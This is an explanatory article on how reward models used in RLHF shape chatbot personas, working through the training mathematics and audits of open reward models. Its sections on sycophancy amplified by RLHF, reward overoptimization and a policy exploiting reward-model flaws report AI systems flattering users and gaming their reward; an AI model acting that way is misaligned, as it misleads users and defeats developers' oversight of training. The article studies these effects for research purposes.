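# Do open reward models explain the personas of the language models trained on them?

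## Reward models, policies and personas

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward. Developers train a chatbot by adjusting it so that its responses score higher. Researchers call the chatbot under training the *policy*. Its *persona* is its consistent manner across conversations, such as how warm or long-winded it is. Because training pushes the policy toward high scores, its persona may come from the reward model. For example, a reward model that scores warm answers higher may produce a warm chatbot. Anyone can download certain reward models and test what they score highly, but drawing a conclusion about a chatbot from such a test takes several more steps, any of which can fail.

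### From raw text to a preference pair

Training begins with a network whose parameters are random numbers. In pretraining, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers feed the network large bodies of text, and it learns to predict each token (a word or word fragment) from the ones before it. The resulting model can continue any text, but it is not yet an assistant. If a user writes that their sourdough came out flat and asks why, the model may well continue with another baker's complaint, like the next post on a web forum.

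In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers teach the model to answer by training it further on instructions paired with good responses. The post-training guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this as teaching the model "to produce answers in the right shape". The model also picks up the manner of the examples, so a model trained on cheerful ones can be cheerful before any reward model has scored its responses.

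The next step is to collect preferences. The fine-tuned model writes two or more responses to the same prompt, and a person or another AI marks the better one. One response to the baker might read "The dough needed a longer rise." Another might read "Oh no, that happens to every baker! The dough needed a longer rise." Once labelled, the two form a *preference pair*, with one response "chosen" and the other "rejected". Developers collect these pairs in bulk. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), on a Chinese family of language models, describes the use of up to 2.4 million pairs covering dialogue, poetry, code and mathematics.

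### Fitting the reward model

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, called its *base model*, by changing the output. The InternLM2 team started from their own fine-tuned model, replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and read the score from a special token at the end of each response.

They then fit the scores to the labels, usually with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give it in its standard form. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward for response *y* to prompt *x*, the probability that response 1 beats response 2 is

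$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

If the warm sourdough answer scores 2.0 and the plain one 1.0, the predicted chance that a labeler picks the warm one is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Training penalizes the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the labeler's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the labeler picked the warm answer and 1.31 if they picked the plain one, and training adjusts the two scores to reduce it.

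The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 9.0 and 8.0 would give the same 73%, so a reward of 2.0 means nothing by itself, and an auditor has to compare responses to the same prompt. The formula also turns small human preferences into rewards. If labelers choose the warmer of two otherwise identical answers 60% of the time, the best-fitting gap is the natural log of 0.6/0.4, about 0.41, and every warm answer receives that bonus.

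### Raising the score

Developers then use the reward model to train the policy. The whole procedure, from preferences to trained policy, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The long-standing algorithm for the last stage is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and another network, the critic, estimates the expected score. PPO makes responses that score above the estimate more probable and the rest less probable, and it keeps each update small.

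Training usually subtracts a *KL penalty* from the reward, as *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes. The penalty grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the *reference policy*, the model as it stood before this stage. The strength of the penalty is written β, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. The InternLM2 team set β at 0.01, and Malik and colleagues mostly used 0.05 in their experiments. The first penalty is not necessarily five times weaker than the second, because the effect of β depends on how widely the rewards are spread. How much the reward model's preferences shape the policy depends on β, and the next section derives the formula.

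Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the critic. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, and the algorithm scores each against the rest of the group. If the group is the two sourdough answers, the average reward is 1.5, so training makes the warm answer more likely and the plain one less likely. If every answer in the group were equally warm, warmth would not affect the comparison, and training would not change it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes PPO as the main algorithm behind GPT-4 and Claude, and GRPO as the most widely used one for training reasoning models.

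A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy. In *best-of-N* selection, the policy generates N responses and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. This doesn't change the policy, so any change in manner lasts only while selection is in use. Malik and colleagues used this method with 16 responses per prompt and 113 reward models.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, making chosen responses more probable relative to rejected ones. The labelers' preferences can still influence the policy, but DPO uses no separate reward model that an auditor could examine.

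### Open reward models and AI judges

A reward model is *open* if anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make up the network. Three families appear often in the research. The Chinese company Skywork AI has released two generations of reward models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the second, which consists of eight models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters trained on 26 million preference pairs. Yang and colleagues continued to train the GRM models on text generation while teaching them to score, so that the models would cope better with unfamiliar prompts. The InternLM2 family includes a reward model of 20 billion parameters.

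Auditors mostly choose reward models from a public leaderboard. *RewardBench* (2024), the first such leaderboard, tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Its successor, *RewardBench 2*, by Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts, most with one right response and three wrong ones. It covers factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. It does not test for warmth or flattery, so a high rank does not show which conversational manner a reward model scores highly. Liu and colleagues also found that 16 of the top 20 models on the original RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or were trained on very similar data, so ten audited reward models may provide far fewer than ten independent cases.

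An auditor who has a reward model's weights can score any text as often as needed. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) scored every token in a model's vocabulary as a one-word answer to a question. That vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens for models built on Google's Gemma and 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3. An auditor can also change one phrase in a response and score it again, compare the reward model with its base model, or train a new policy against the reward model and examine the policy's outputs.

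Trained reward models now share their role with AI judges, which are general-purpose language models that check a response against a written list of criteria, called a *rubric*. *Rubricon* (2026) trained the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on 1,204 health questions, using Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as the judge. It compared two sets of rubrics with everything else held fixed, and one set gave better health answers than the other at every checkpoint. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests small judges, with 1.7 billion parameters. People can read a rubric, so if it asks for an empathetic tone, they can see the source of a warm persona. But the judge can also bring biases that no rubric mentions, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists inherited judge bias as the drawback of AI feedback in general.

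*What Broke & Why* reports that developers often skip preference tuning when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code. A persona that emerges from a run without preference tuning needs an explanation other than a learned reward model's preferences.

### Five traits

Researchers break a persona down into traits that they can count. The five below recur throughout the evidence, here with invented examples.

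| Trait | Meaning | Response without it | Response with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Friendliness or concern in the wording | "You have 30 days to return the shoes." | "I'm sorry they didn't fit! You have 30 days to return the shoes." |
| Hedging | Words that lower the certainty of a claim | "Ibuprofen reduces fever." | "Ibuprofen may help to reduce fever, though this can vary." |
| Verbosity | More words than the content needs | "The capital of Australia is Canberra." | "Australia is a country with a capital city, and the capital city of Australia is Canberra." |
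| Flattery | Praise that the user or their work has not earned | "Your second paragraph repeats the first." | "What a brilliant essay! Your second paragraph repeats the first." |
| Moral commentary | Ethical judgment that nobody asked for | "Place the mousetrap along the wall." | "Place the mousetrap along the wall. Do consider whether killing mice is right." |

Flattery is one form of *sycophancy*, which also covers agreeing with a user who is wrong. Hedging is a fault only when the evidence is firm; a doctor who says "probably" may be accurate. All five right-hand responses gain their trait by adding words, so the other four traits are confounded with verbosity. An auditor who finds that warm responses score higher therefore has to show that the reward is for warmth rather than length.

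### What an explanation has to show

The claim that a reward model explains a trait in a policy has four parts: the reward model gives higher scores to responses with the trait; it does so on responses the policy actually writes; training against the reward model increases the trait; and other causes do not account for the increase.

The preference is the easiest part to test. An auditor writes two versions of a response that differ, as far as possible, only in the trait. These versions form a *counterfactual pair*, and the average change in reward over many such pairs is the *isolated reward effect*. For the two sourdough answers, the effect would be 1.0.

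A policy, however, learns from its own responses, where traits often occur together. Suppose its warm answers also tend to be vague. The reward model may then score them below the plain answers despite the bonus for warmth, and training will make the policy less warm. The result depends on the *reward association*, which is how strongly the trait goes with high reward among the policy's own responses. It can differ from the isolated effect in size and even in sign. If the policy never produces a trait, there is nothing to reward. *What Broke & Why* notes that reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes" and gives the example of a model learning to write search queries. Before fine-tuning, every query was malformed, so every attempt failed the format check and the reward stayed flat.

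Measuring the policy before and after training would show whether training then raises the trait. An increase isn't guaranteed. Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models and found that reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy. These tests measured skill, and manner might carry over more readily, but they show that differences between reward models can fail to appear in the policies trained on them.

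A persona could also come from the fine-tuning examples, the pretraining text, or the hidden instructions that a company puts in front of every conversation. The hardest alternative to rule out is a shared base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models carry over leanings from their base models. A policy trained from the same base model may therefore resemble the reward model without having been shaped by it. The cleanest check is to train the same policy twice, on the same prompts, against reward models that differ in the trait.

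Most published audits measure the reward model without training or testing a policy, so they can support the claim about preference but do not settle the other three.

Outsiders cannot test even that much for the best-known chatbots, because the reward models behind them are not public. Some other reward models are. The chipmaker Nvidia published one in 2024, which Liu and colleagues include in their comparison, and Malik and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, have released several since. Christian, Kirk and colleagues therefore overstated the case in 2025 when they wrote that no major lab had released a reward model. But none of these models was used to train ChatGPT or Claude. The closest outsiders can get is *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (2026), in which the OpenAI researchers Sodhi, Li and colleagues describe what two in-house reward models favor.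 A later section discusses their findings.

A single published reward model would not fully explain a chatbot's persona either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes commercial RLHF as a process in which developers keep revising the preference data and the reward models. The InternLM2 team went through three rounds. When they found the policy exploiting a flaw in the reward model, they added 20 to 100 preference pairs aimed at that flaw, which largely stopped the exploitation. A chatbot's persona may therefore reflect several successive reward models, including versions that its developers have since replaced.

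## What the mathematics of training predicts

In an idealized case, the reference policy, the reward model and β determine the trained policy exactly. The resulting formula shows how much a reward for warmth should change a policy's warmth, and how a policy can acquire a trait that lowers the reward model's score.

### The ideal trained policy

For each prompt, RLHF looks for the policy with the highest average reward after the KL penalty, which is β times the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. The solution is

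$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where π_ref(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the reference policy gives response *y* to prompt *x*, and *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Ideal training thus multiplies the old probability of each response by *e*^(r/β) and rescales.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a short proof. For any policy at all, the quantity that training maximizes equals β log *Z*(*x*) minus β times the divergence between that policy and the one in the formula. The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so no other policy can do better. (Their paper, like that of Christian and colleagues, writes β for the reciprocal of the usual quantity, so that a larger β means more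 movement.)

If the reference policy writes each of the two sourdough answers half the time, and the rewards are 2.0 for the warm one and 1.0 for the plain one, then at β = 1 the weights are 7.39 and 2.72, and the warm answer rises to 73%. Because the policy started out even, this matches the share of labelers who would pick the warm answer under the Bradley–Terry formula. At β = 0.05, the value that Malik and colleagues mostly used, the warm answer becomes *e*^20 times as likely as the plain one, or about 485 million to one. Even a 60–40 preference among labelers, which produces a reward gap of 0.41, would give odds of about 3,300 to one. In theory, then, a policy trained with a weak KL penalty almost always gives the answer that a small majority prefers. Real training runs stop well short of this, for reasons given at the end of the section.

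### A constant reward gap multiplies the odds

Suppose that responses with a trait all score Δ more than responses without it, and that nothing else affects the reward. The formula then multiplies the probability of every response with the trait by the same factor, and that factor is *e*^(Δ/β) times the one for the other responses. *Z*(*x*) cancels, which leaves

$$\text{odds after training} = e^{\Delta/\beta} \times \text{odds before training}$$

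The odds are the probability of the trait divided by the probability of its absence. A trait that appears in 10% of responses has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. If Δ/β = 2, training multiplies this by 7.39 to get 0.82, which is a rate of about 45%. The starting rate makes an enormous difference:

| Rate before training | Rate after training with Δ/β = 2 |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 6.9% |
| 10% | 45% |
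| 50% | 88% |
| 90% | 98.5% |

The reward model's preference is the same in every row, yet one policy changes its manner completely and another hardly changes. A trait that starts at 0.01% would need Δ/β of about 9.2 to reach half of all responses. An auditor who has measured only Δ therefore still needs β and the trait's starting rate to make the prediction, and the starting rate comes largely from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning.

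Rewards usually vary among responses that share a trait. Shapira and colleagues show that training then multiplies the odds of the trait by the average of *e*^(r/β) over responses with the trait, divided by the same average over responses without it. If the two reward distributions differ only by a shift of Δ, this ratio is again *e*^(Δ/β). Otherwise, the ratio depends disproportionately on the highest rewards in each group.

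### Traits that occur together with high reward

Most traits come with others, and the reward responds to all of them at once. The relevant quantity is then the covariance between trait and reward: the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive if responses with more of the trait tend to score higher. Let *g*(*y*) be the amount of the trait in a response, such as its word count, or 1 if it contains an apology and 0 if not. Shapira and colleagues prove that

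$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] = \text{Cov}_{\pi}(g, r)$$

The left side is the rate at which the average level of the trait changes as the strength of optimization, 1/β, increases. For the proof, the formula gives the average of *g* as the sum of π_ref · *g* · *e*^(r/β) over all responses, divided by *Z*(*x*). Differentiating with respect to 1/β multiplies each term in both sums by *r*, and the quotient rule then gives the average of *g* · *r* minus the product of the averages of *g* and *r*.

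If a trait is either present or absent, and a fraction *p* of the policy's responses currently show it, the covariance equals *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference in average reward between responses with and without the trait. *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when *p* is 50% and approaches zero near 0% and 100%, in line with the table above. If a policy has learned a fact so well that it almost never endorses a user's mistake about it, training has almost no sycophancy to amplify on that prompt.

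This covariance is the precise definition of the reward association from the previous section. It applies to a single prompt and the current policy, so it can change during training.

In the following example it has the opposite sign to the isolated reward effect. Imagine a reward model that gives 1 point for a correct answer and takes off 0.1 for bullet points. The policy mostly uses bullets when it knows the answer:

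| Response | Share before | Reward | Share after, at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with bullets | 40% | 0.9 | 56.3% |
| Correct, without bullets | 10% | 1.0 | 15.6% |
| Wrong, with bullets | 10% | −0.1 | 5.2% |
| Wrong, without bullets | 40% | 0.0 | 22.9% |

Training raises the share of responses with bullets from 50% to about 62%. Responses with bullets are mostly correct, so their average reward is 0.7, compared with 0.2 for the others. The covariance between bullets and reward is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, so the rule predicts that the share will initially rise by 12.5 percentage points per unit of 1/β. An auditor who added bullets to a response and scored it again would find a loss of 0.1 every time. That measurement would be accurate, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that training will make bullets rarer.

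In the same example, stronger optimization eventually makes bullets less common. The share of responses with bullets peaks at about 72% when β is near 0.29, then falls to 60% at β = 0.1 and 35% at β = 0.05. By then virtually every response is correct, and the only remaining difference in reward is the 0.1 for leaving out bullets. The isolated effect therefore predicts the eventual direction of change, provided that training goes far enough and the policy writes enough correct answers without bullets to learn from. At moderate optimization strength, the direction depends on the association instead. Later sections describe training runs in which traits rose or fell together in this way.

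Shapira and colleagues tested whether differences in average reward predict whether sycophancy increases or decreases. They used three open reward models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters and factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or doubts the one just given. For each question, they generated 64 responses that sided with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the responses that sided with the user had the higher average reward. They then used a reward model to select the best of N responses from a different policy. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the questions where siding with the user scored higher and decreased on the others, as predicted.

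This experiment measured both the reward model and the responses it selected, but it involved no training. A separately released version of the policy trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the version before PPO. That is consistent with the account but doesn't link the increase to any of the three reward models. The paper also acknowledges a confound. The agreeing responses and the corrections came from different instructions, so part of the reward gap may reflect an encouraging tone or a difference in length.

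Shapira and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to fit every comparison, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses equals the average log-odds of labelers choosing the agreeing one. This gap can be negative even when labelers choose agreement most of the time. Suppose 95% of agreeing responses win 60% of their comparisons, and the other 5%, which endorse something outrageous, win one in 10,000. Labelers then choose agreement 57% of the time, but the average log-odds are about −0.08, so weak optimization will reduce agreement.

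Collecting more labels does not remove a bias that labelers share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes this point about tired or distressed raters: averaging removes their random errors but not a shift in one direction. The paper also hypothesizes that strain makes raters reward emotional validation, and it proposes a way to test this but has not yet done so.

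### Which features of a score matter

Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt does not change the policy, because it multiplies all the weights by the same factor and *Z*(*x*) cancels that factor. Only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt affect the policy. If a reward model gives every answer about tax law 5 points less than every answer about sourdough, that gap has no effect. An audit that pools different prompts can therefore be misleading. For example, requests for essays produce long answers, and if a reward model also scores essays highly, length and reward will correlate across the pooled prompts even when length has no effect on reward within each prompt.

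The same constant appears when Christian and colleagues run the formula backwards. For nearly any two policies, the second is the ideal result of training the first against the reward

$$r(x,y) = c(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)}$$

with *c*(*x*) free for every prompt. An auditor who has a policy from before and after training can calculate this implied reward and compare it with the scores of the actual reward model. But some implied reward exists for almost every change in a policy, whatever caused it. That a reward *could* explain a new persona is therefore no evidence that one did.

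The scale of the rewards, unlike the constant, strongly affects the trained policy. Doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses identically, and get the same accuracy on a leaderboard, but produce quite different policies because one spreads its scores more widely. Rescaling that preserves the order of the scores doesn't change which response best-of-N selection picks, so a best-of-N test will miss differences in scale that would affect a trained policy.

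Some algorithms rescale rewards during training. In its original form, GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. Two answers with rewards of 2.0 and 1.0 then change the policy as much as two answers with rewards of 1.51 and 1.49. A tiny bonus for warmth can therefore become the whole training signal on a prompt where all the answers are equally good, but it nearly disappears where they range from excellent to wrong. PPO implementations often divide by the spread of a whole batch instead. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that this multiplies the effective β by the spread, which changes during training.

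### Overoptimization

The formula takes the reward model's scores as given, whether or not they track what people want. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI described what happens when they don't, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimized policies against the smaller ones. As optimization continued, the policies' scores from the smaller models kept rising, but their scores from the large model rose at first, then levelled off and fell. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call the pattern "Goodhart-like", after the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it, and cite later work by Rafailov and colleagues that found related failures in methods such as DPO.

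The exponential explains why training against a reward model can first improve answers and then make them worse. As β shrinks, the policy concentrates on the responses with the highest scores, which the reward model is especially likely to have overestimated. For example, a modest bonus for detail may help at first, since detailed answers are often better, but later produce padding.

Strong optimization can also reverse the direction of a trait even when the reward model makes no errors. Shapira and colleagues construct such a case, illustrated here with invented numbers. Half of a policy's responses hedge, and every hedged response scores 1. Of the blunt responses, 95% score 0 and 5% are brilliant and score 3. Hedged responses average 1 and blunt ones 0.15, and at β = 1 hedging rises from 50% to 58%. With stronger optimization, at β = 0.5, hedging falls to 26% because the brilliant responses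 now make up most of the output. An audit that reports average rewards would miss this reversal, as would a small sample that happened to contain no brilliant responses.

### Correcting one bias at a time

Developers who find an unwanted preference in a reward model often try to subtract it, but this can also reduce the gain in correct answers. In the bullet-point example, holding bullets at 50% at β = 1 would require a further penalty of 0.47 points on top of the existing 0.1, according to the formula that Shapira and colleagues derive for the smallest sufficient correction. Correct answers would then rise to 66% instead of 72%, because the penalty falls mostly on correct answers.

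*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth et al., May 2026), written mostly by Stanford researchers, studies this problem in general. It distinguishes a "true" reward, which represents what developers want, from a learned reward that also depends on spurious traits such as length or expressed confidence. An audit uses linear regression on a fixed set of prompts and responses to estimate how much the learned reward depends on each trait. The standard correction subtracts the estimated contribution of one trait. If the developer then repeats the audit, it will show no dependence on that trait and unchanged dependence on the others. The algebra of regression guarantees this result, so passing the repeat audit provides no information about the policy.

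The paper sorts corrections by what happens to the ideal policy when the corrected reward replaces the original:

| True reward of the policy | No other spurious trait shifts | Another spurious trait shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution |

Its main theorem is that scores on a fixed audit set are not enough to determine which of these outcomes will occur. There are four situations with the same learned reward, true reward, correction, audit set and β, and therefore the same value for every possible score on the audit set. They differ only in the reference policy, but each ends in a different outcome: success, contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection. The theorem holds even if the audit can use the true reward, which no real audit has.

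The proof is an explicit example. Responses have three numerical features, which one can think of as length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, the learned reward is the sum of all three, and the correction removes length. In the audit set the features are uncorrelated. In the reference policies they are correlated, and the ideal policy moves each feature in proportion to its covariance with reward:

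| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −½ | 0 | +1/(2β) | Success |
| ½ | −½ | −1/(2β) | +1/(2β) | Contaminated success |
| ½ | Slightly positive (δ) | −1/(2β) | −δ/β | Bias substitution |
| 0 | ½ | 0 | −1/(2β) | Overcorrection |

Removing the reward for length helps if a policy's long responses tend to be its worse ones, but it removes some of the pressure toward quality if they tend to be its better ones. The audit set contains no information about which kind of policy the developer will train.

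The definition of "substitution" counts any shift in another spurious trait, up or down. In the third row, confidence decreases along with length. Changing that correlation to −½ would make confidence increase instead, as the name suggests, so this does not undermine the theorem. But a count of substitutions under this definition may include shifts that are not new biases.

The theorem also implies that the same uncorrected reward model can change manner differently in different policies. In the same example, training on the original learned reward raises confidence by 1/β if length and confidence are uncorrelated in the reference policy, and by 1.5/β if their correlation is ½.

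The result assumes single responses, bounded rewards and features, traits that do not duplicate one another, and a policy that reaches the ideal solution. It proves that four situations with identical audit scores and different outcomes exist, but it does not show that audits usually mislead. Most importantly, the proof needs an audit set that differs from the reference policy's own output. Lamparth and colleagues note that if the audited responses come from the reference policy, and β is known, an auditor can weight them by *e*^(r/β) and estimate the trained policy's traits directly. This estimate becomes unreliable when training favors responses that the reference policy rarely writes, because the sample will contain few or none of them.

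A companion theorem shows that, to classify the correction, it is enough to measure the true reward and all the other spurious traits in the policies trained before and after it. The proof is short because those measurements define the categories. In practice, nobody can measure the true reward or list every spurious trait. The framework also extends to DPO, where the reward implied by the policy's change takes the place of a reward model.

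In the paper's experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model from Meta, with GRPO for 600 steps at β = 0.02. The reward model was an 8-billion-parameter member of the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. To correct for length, they subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting.

| Measurement | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
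|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model states in its answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well stated confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 = chance, 1 = perfectly) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and the rate at which the model gave in to users showed no statistically significant change. Runs without a penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy where they had been before training, so the penalty must have caused the damage. The design is strong because Lamparth and colleagues trained the policies, varied only the reward and measured the outcome. They argue that optimization shifted from length to confidence, because a policy that must be brief drops its hedges and reward models score confident answers higher. That is plausible, but the rise in confidence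 is small next to the 15-point fall in accuracy. Shorter answers may also leave out intermediate facts that help the model recall the right one.

They also tested two published length corrections on five reward models with best-of-N selection. The one from Huang and colleagues (2025) adjusts scores by a smooth curve fitted to length. On general instructions, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length across all prompts together from 0.316 to 0.037. Within single prompts, however, the four strongest reward models scored longer answers lower after the correction, three of them by a larger margin than their original bias. On grade-school mathematics problems, all five scored longer answers higher, and for the same four the correlation was stronger than before. The correction had removed a correlation between prompts, which does not affect training, and worsened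 the correlations within prompts, which do. Its effect on the selected answers was less uniform. The win rate on general instructions fell in two cases and rose in two others, and accuracy in mathematics fell by 3.6 points in one. The other correction, by Fein and colleagues (2026), improved results for four of the five reward models.

In a third study, Lamparth and colleagues looked for coupled traits in policies. They collected 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts asking whether the poster had behaved badly, and chose posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. By the covariance rule, a penalty on length could make these models more sycophantic. The training experiment showed no such increase, although it used a different model and test of sycophancy.

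The paper ends its argument with a survey of 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reports enough to show that it removed one bias without changing another. In five, counting the new tests, true reward fell in at least one setting. Twelve others report that the trained or selected responses improved, but without comprehensively measuring other spurious traits. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on the policy's true reward.

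### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula predicts the direction of a trait's change better than its size. Training approaches the ideal policy but may stop far from it. In the length experiment, the strongest penalty subtracted 0.08 points per token. At β = 0.02, the formula makes a response about 55 times less likely for each additional token, unless a higher score from the reward model offsets the penalty. Taken literally, that predicts drastically shorter answers, but the average fell by only 34 tokens. Rescaling rewards within groups may explain part of the discrepancy, and training for only 600 steps may explain more of it.

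Training also works from samples, whereas the formula covers every possible response. If a trait occurs in one response out of 10,000, only about one in 600 groups of 16 responses will contain an example. The formula would multiply the odds of this trait by the same factor as for a common one, but a short run may never produce an example of it. By chance, a few early examples with high scores can also establish a habit that another run with the same settings never develops.

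For personas, the largest departure from the formula is probably that a real policy uses the same parameters for all prompts. The formula solves each prompt separately, so its policy can be warm about baking and cold about tax law. In a real policy, an update that makes answers to unhappy bakers warmer may also make answers about tax warmer, even if the reward model scores warm and cold tax answers equally. A persona depends on this kind of spillover, and the formula has no term for it. An auditor could therefore measure every reward gap correctly and still not know how far a trait will spread.

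Finally, developers train in rounds. If each round uses the previous round's policy as its new reference, the exponents add, so after two rounds the weight on a response is *e*^(r₁/β₁ + r₂/β₂). A small preference for a trait can therefore produce a large change if several successive reward models share it. A preference that appears in only one round may fade if a later reward model gives the trait lower scores.

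## Audits that score one-word answers and opinions

The formulas in the previous section require reward gaps measured on responses that the policy writes. The simplest audits use much shorter texts, either single words or the answer options from an opinion survey. An auditor can score every possible one-word answer, but few conversations with a chatbot consist of single words or survey answers. The studies in this section measured reward models, and in one case their base models, but none trained a policy against a reward model.

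### Scoring every token

Christian and colleagues introduced *exhaustive token search* in 2025. The auditor starts with a question that calls for a value judgment and a very short answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The reward model then scores every token in its vocabulary, including word fragments, emoji and scraps of computer code, as the chatbot's entire reply, and the auditor sorts the tokens by score. Each token needs its own run of the network, so one question takes more than 100,000 runs, but the auditor then knows for certain which single token scores highest and which scores lowest.

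They applied the method to ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, six built on Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2. Nine came from the top 20 of RewardBench. The rankings differed a great deal, even between two GRM models that one developer had trained on the same preference data:

| | GRM built on Gemma (2 billion parameters) | GRM built on Llama (3 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Among the highest | "LOVE", "felicity", "love", "sonder", "wonder", "HOPE" | "freedom", "LOVE", "LIFE", "CONNECTION", "imagination" |
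| Among the lowest | Slurs and words for violence | Fragments of code, "jihadists", "homosexuals" |

("Sonder" is a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own.)

In the Llama-based model, changing "love" to "LOVE" raised the score by 0.97, from 2.28 to 3.25, while replacing it with "freedom" raised it by 1.08, to 3.36. Because capitalization mattered nearly as much as the choice of word, the top row is weak evidence that one model favors love and the other favors freedom. The reward models also use very different scales. Over the tokens that all ten share, one model's average score was about −30 and another's was about 17, so comparisons between models have to use ranks. Ranks leave out the size of the reward gaps, which the formula for the trained policy needs.

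In all ten models, most tokens scored low and a few scored far above the rest. Eight also distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones, judged by a standard list that rates words' sentiment from −5 to 5.

### Framing, common words and human rankings

Most tokens were bad answers to both the positive question and the one asking for the "worst" thing, and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both, so the second ranking was not simply the reverse of the first. With the negative question, the reward models on average distinguished more finely among negative words, but only five of the ten showed this effect. Christian and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a cause in the labeling. Developers ask people which response is better, never which is worse, and this may leave reward models insensitive to differences among bad responses.

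Common English words also tended to score higher. The link was statistically significant in all ten models for the "best" thing, eight for the "greatest" and seven for the "worst". But pleasant words are more common than unpleasant ones, and after a correction for sentiment the counts became two for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst", so much of the apparent effect on the two positive questions came from sentiment. The paper speculates that a bias toward frequent words contributes to the generic prose of chatbots, but a language model already learns to favor frequent words in pretraining.

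For a human comparison, the researchers used EloEverything, a website where visitors see two topics from Wikipedia and choose the one they rank higher. They collected 1.8 million choices by 12,515 visitors and had the reward models score the same topics. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the average agreement was 0.29 between a reward model and the visitors, and 0.55 between two reward models. Five reward models ranked "Unconditional love" first. Another ranked "Sports bra" first, and yet another the book title "Gödel, Escher, Bach", and it would be hard to infer a value from either of these choices.

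The largest disagreements involved sex and identity. The website's visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th among some 7,500 topics, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. Christian and colleagues think safety training may be responsible, because names of minority groups appear so often in rejected responses that reward models learn to give those names low scores. The visitors are not a representative sample, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. A policy trained against such a reward model might learn to avoid mentioning these groups, which would be a change of manner. Nobody in this study checked a policy for this effect.

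### Word lists for values

A list of top tokens is easy to read selectively, so Christian and colleagues (2026) replaced it with word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One pair of lists covers *agency*, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "capability"), and *communion*, meaning relationships with others ("love", "friends"). Another set covers five "moral foundations": care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The researchers also expanded the set of questions to 54. Half ask for the best thing and half for the worst, and each half combines three adjectives, three endings such as "of all time", and three ways of asking for a single word.

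For each question, they ranked the listed words by reward and took the median rank of each category. They used the same ten reward models as before.

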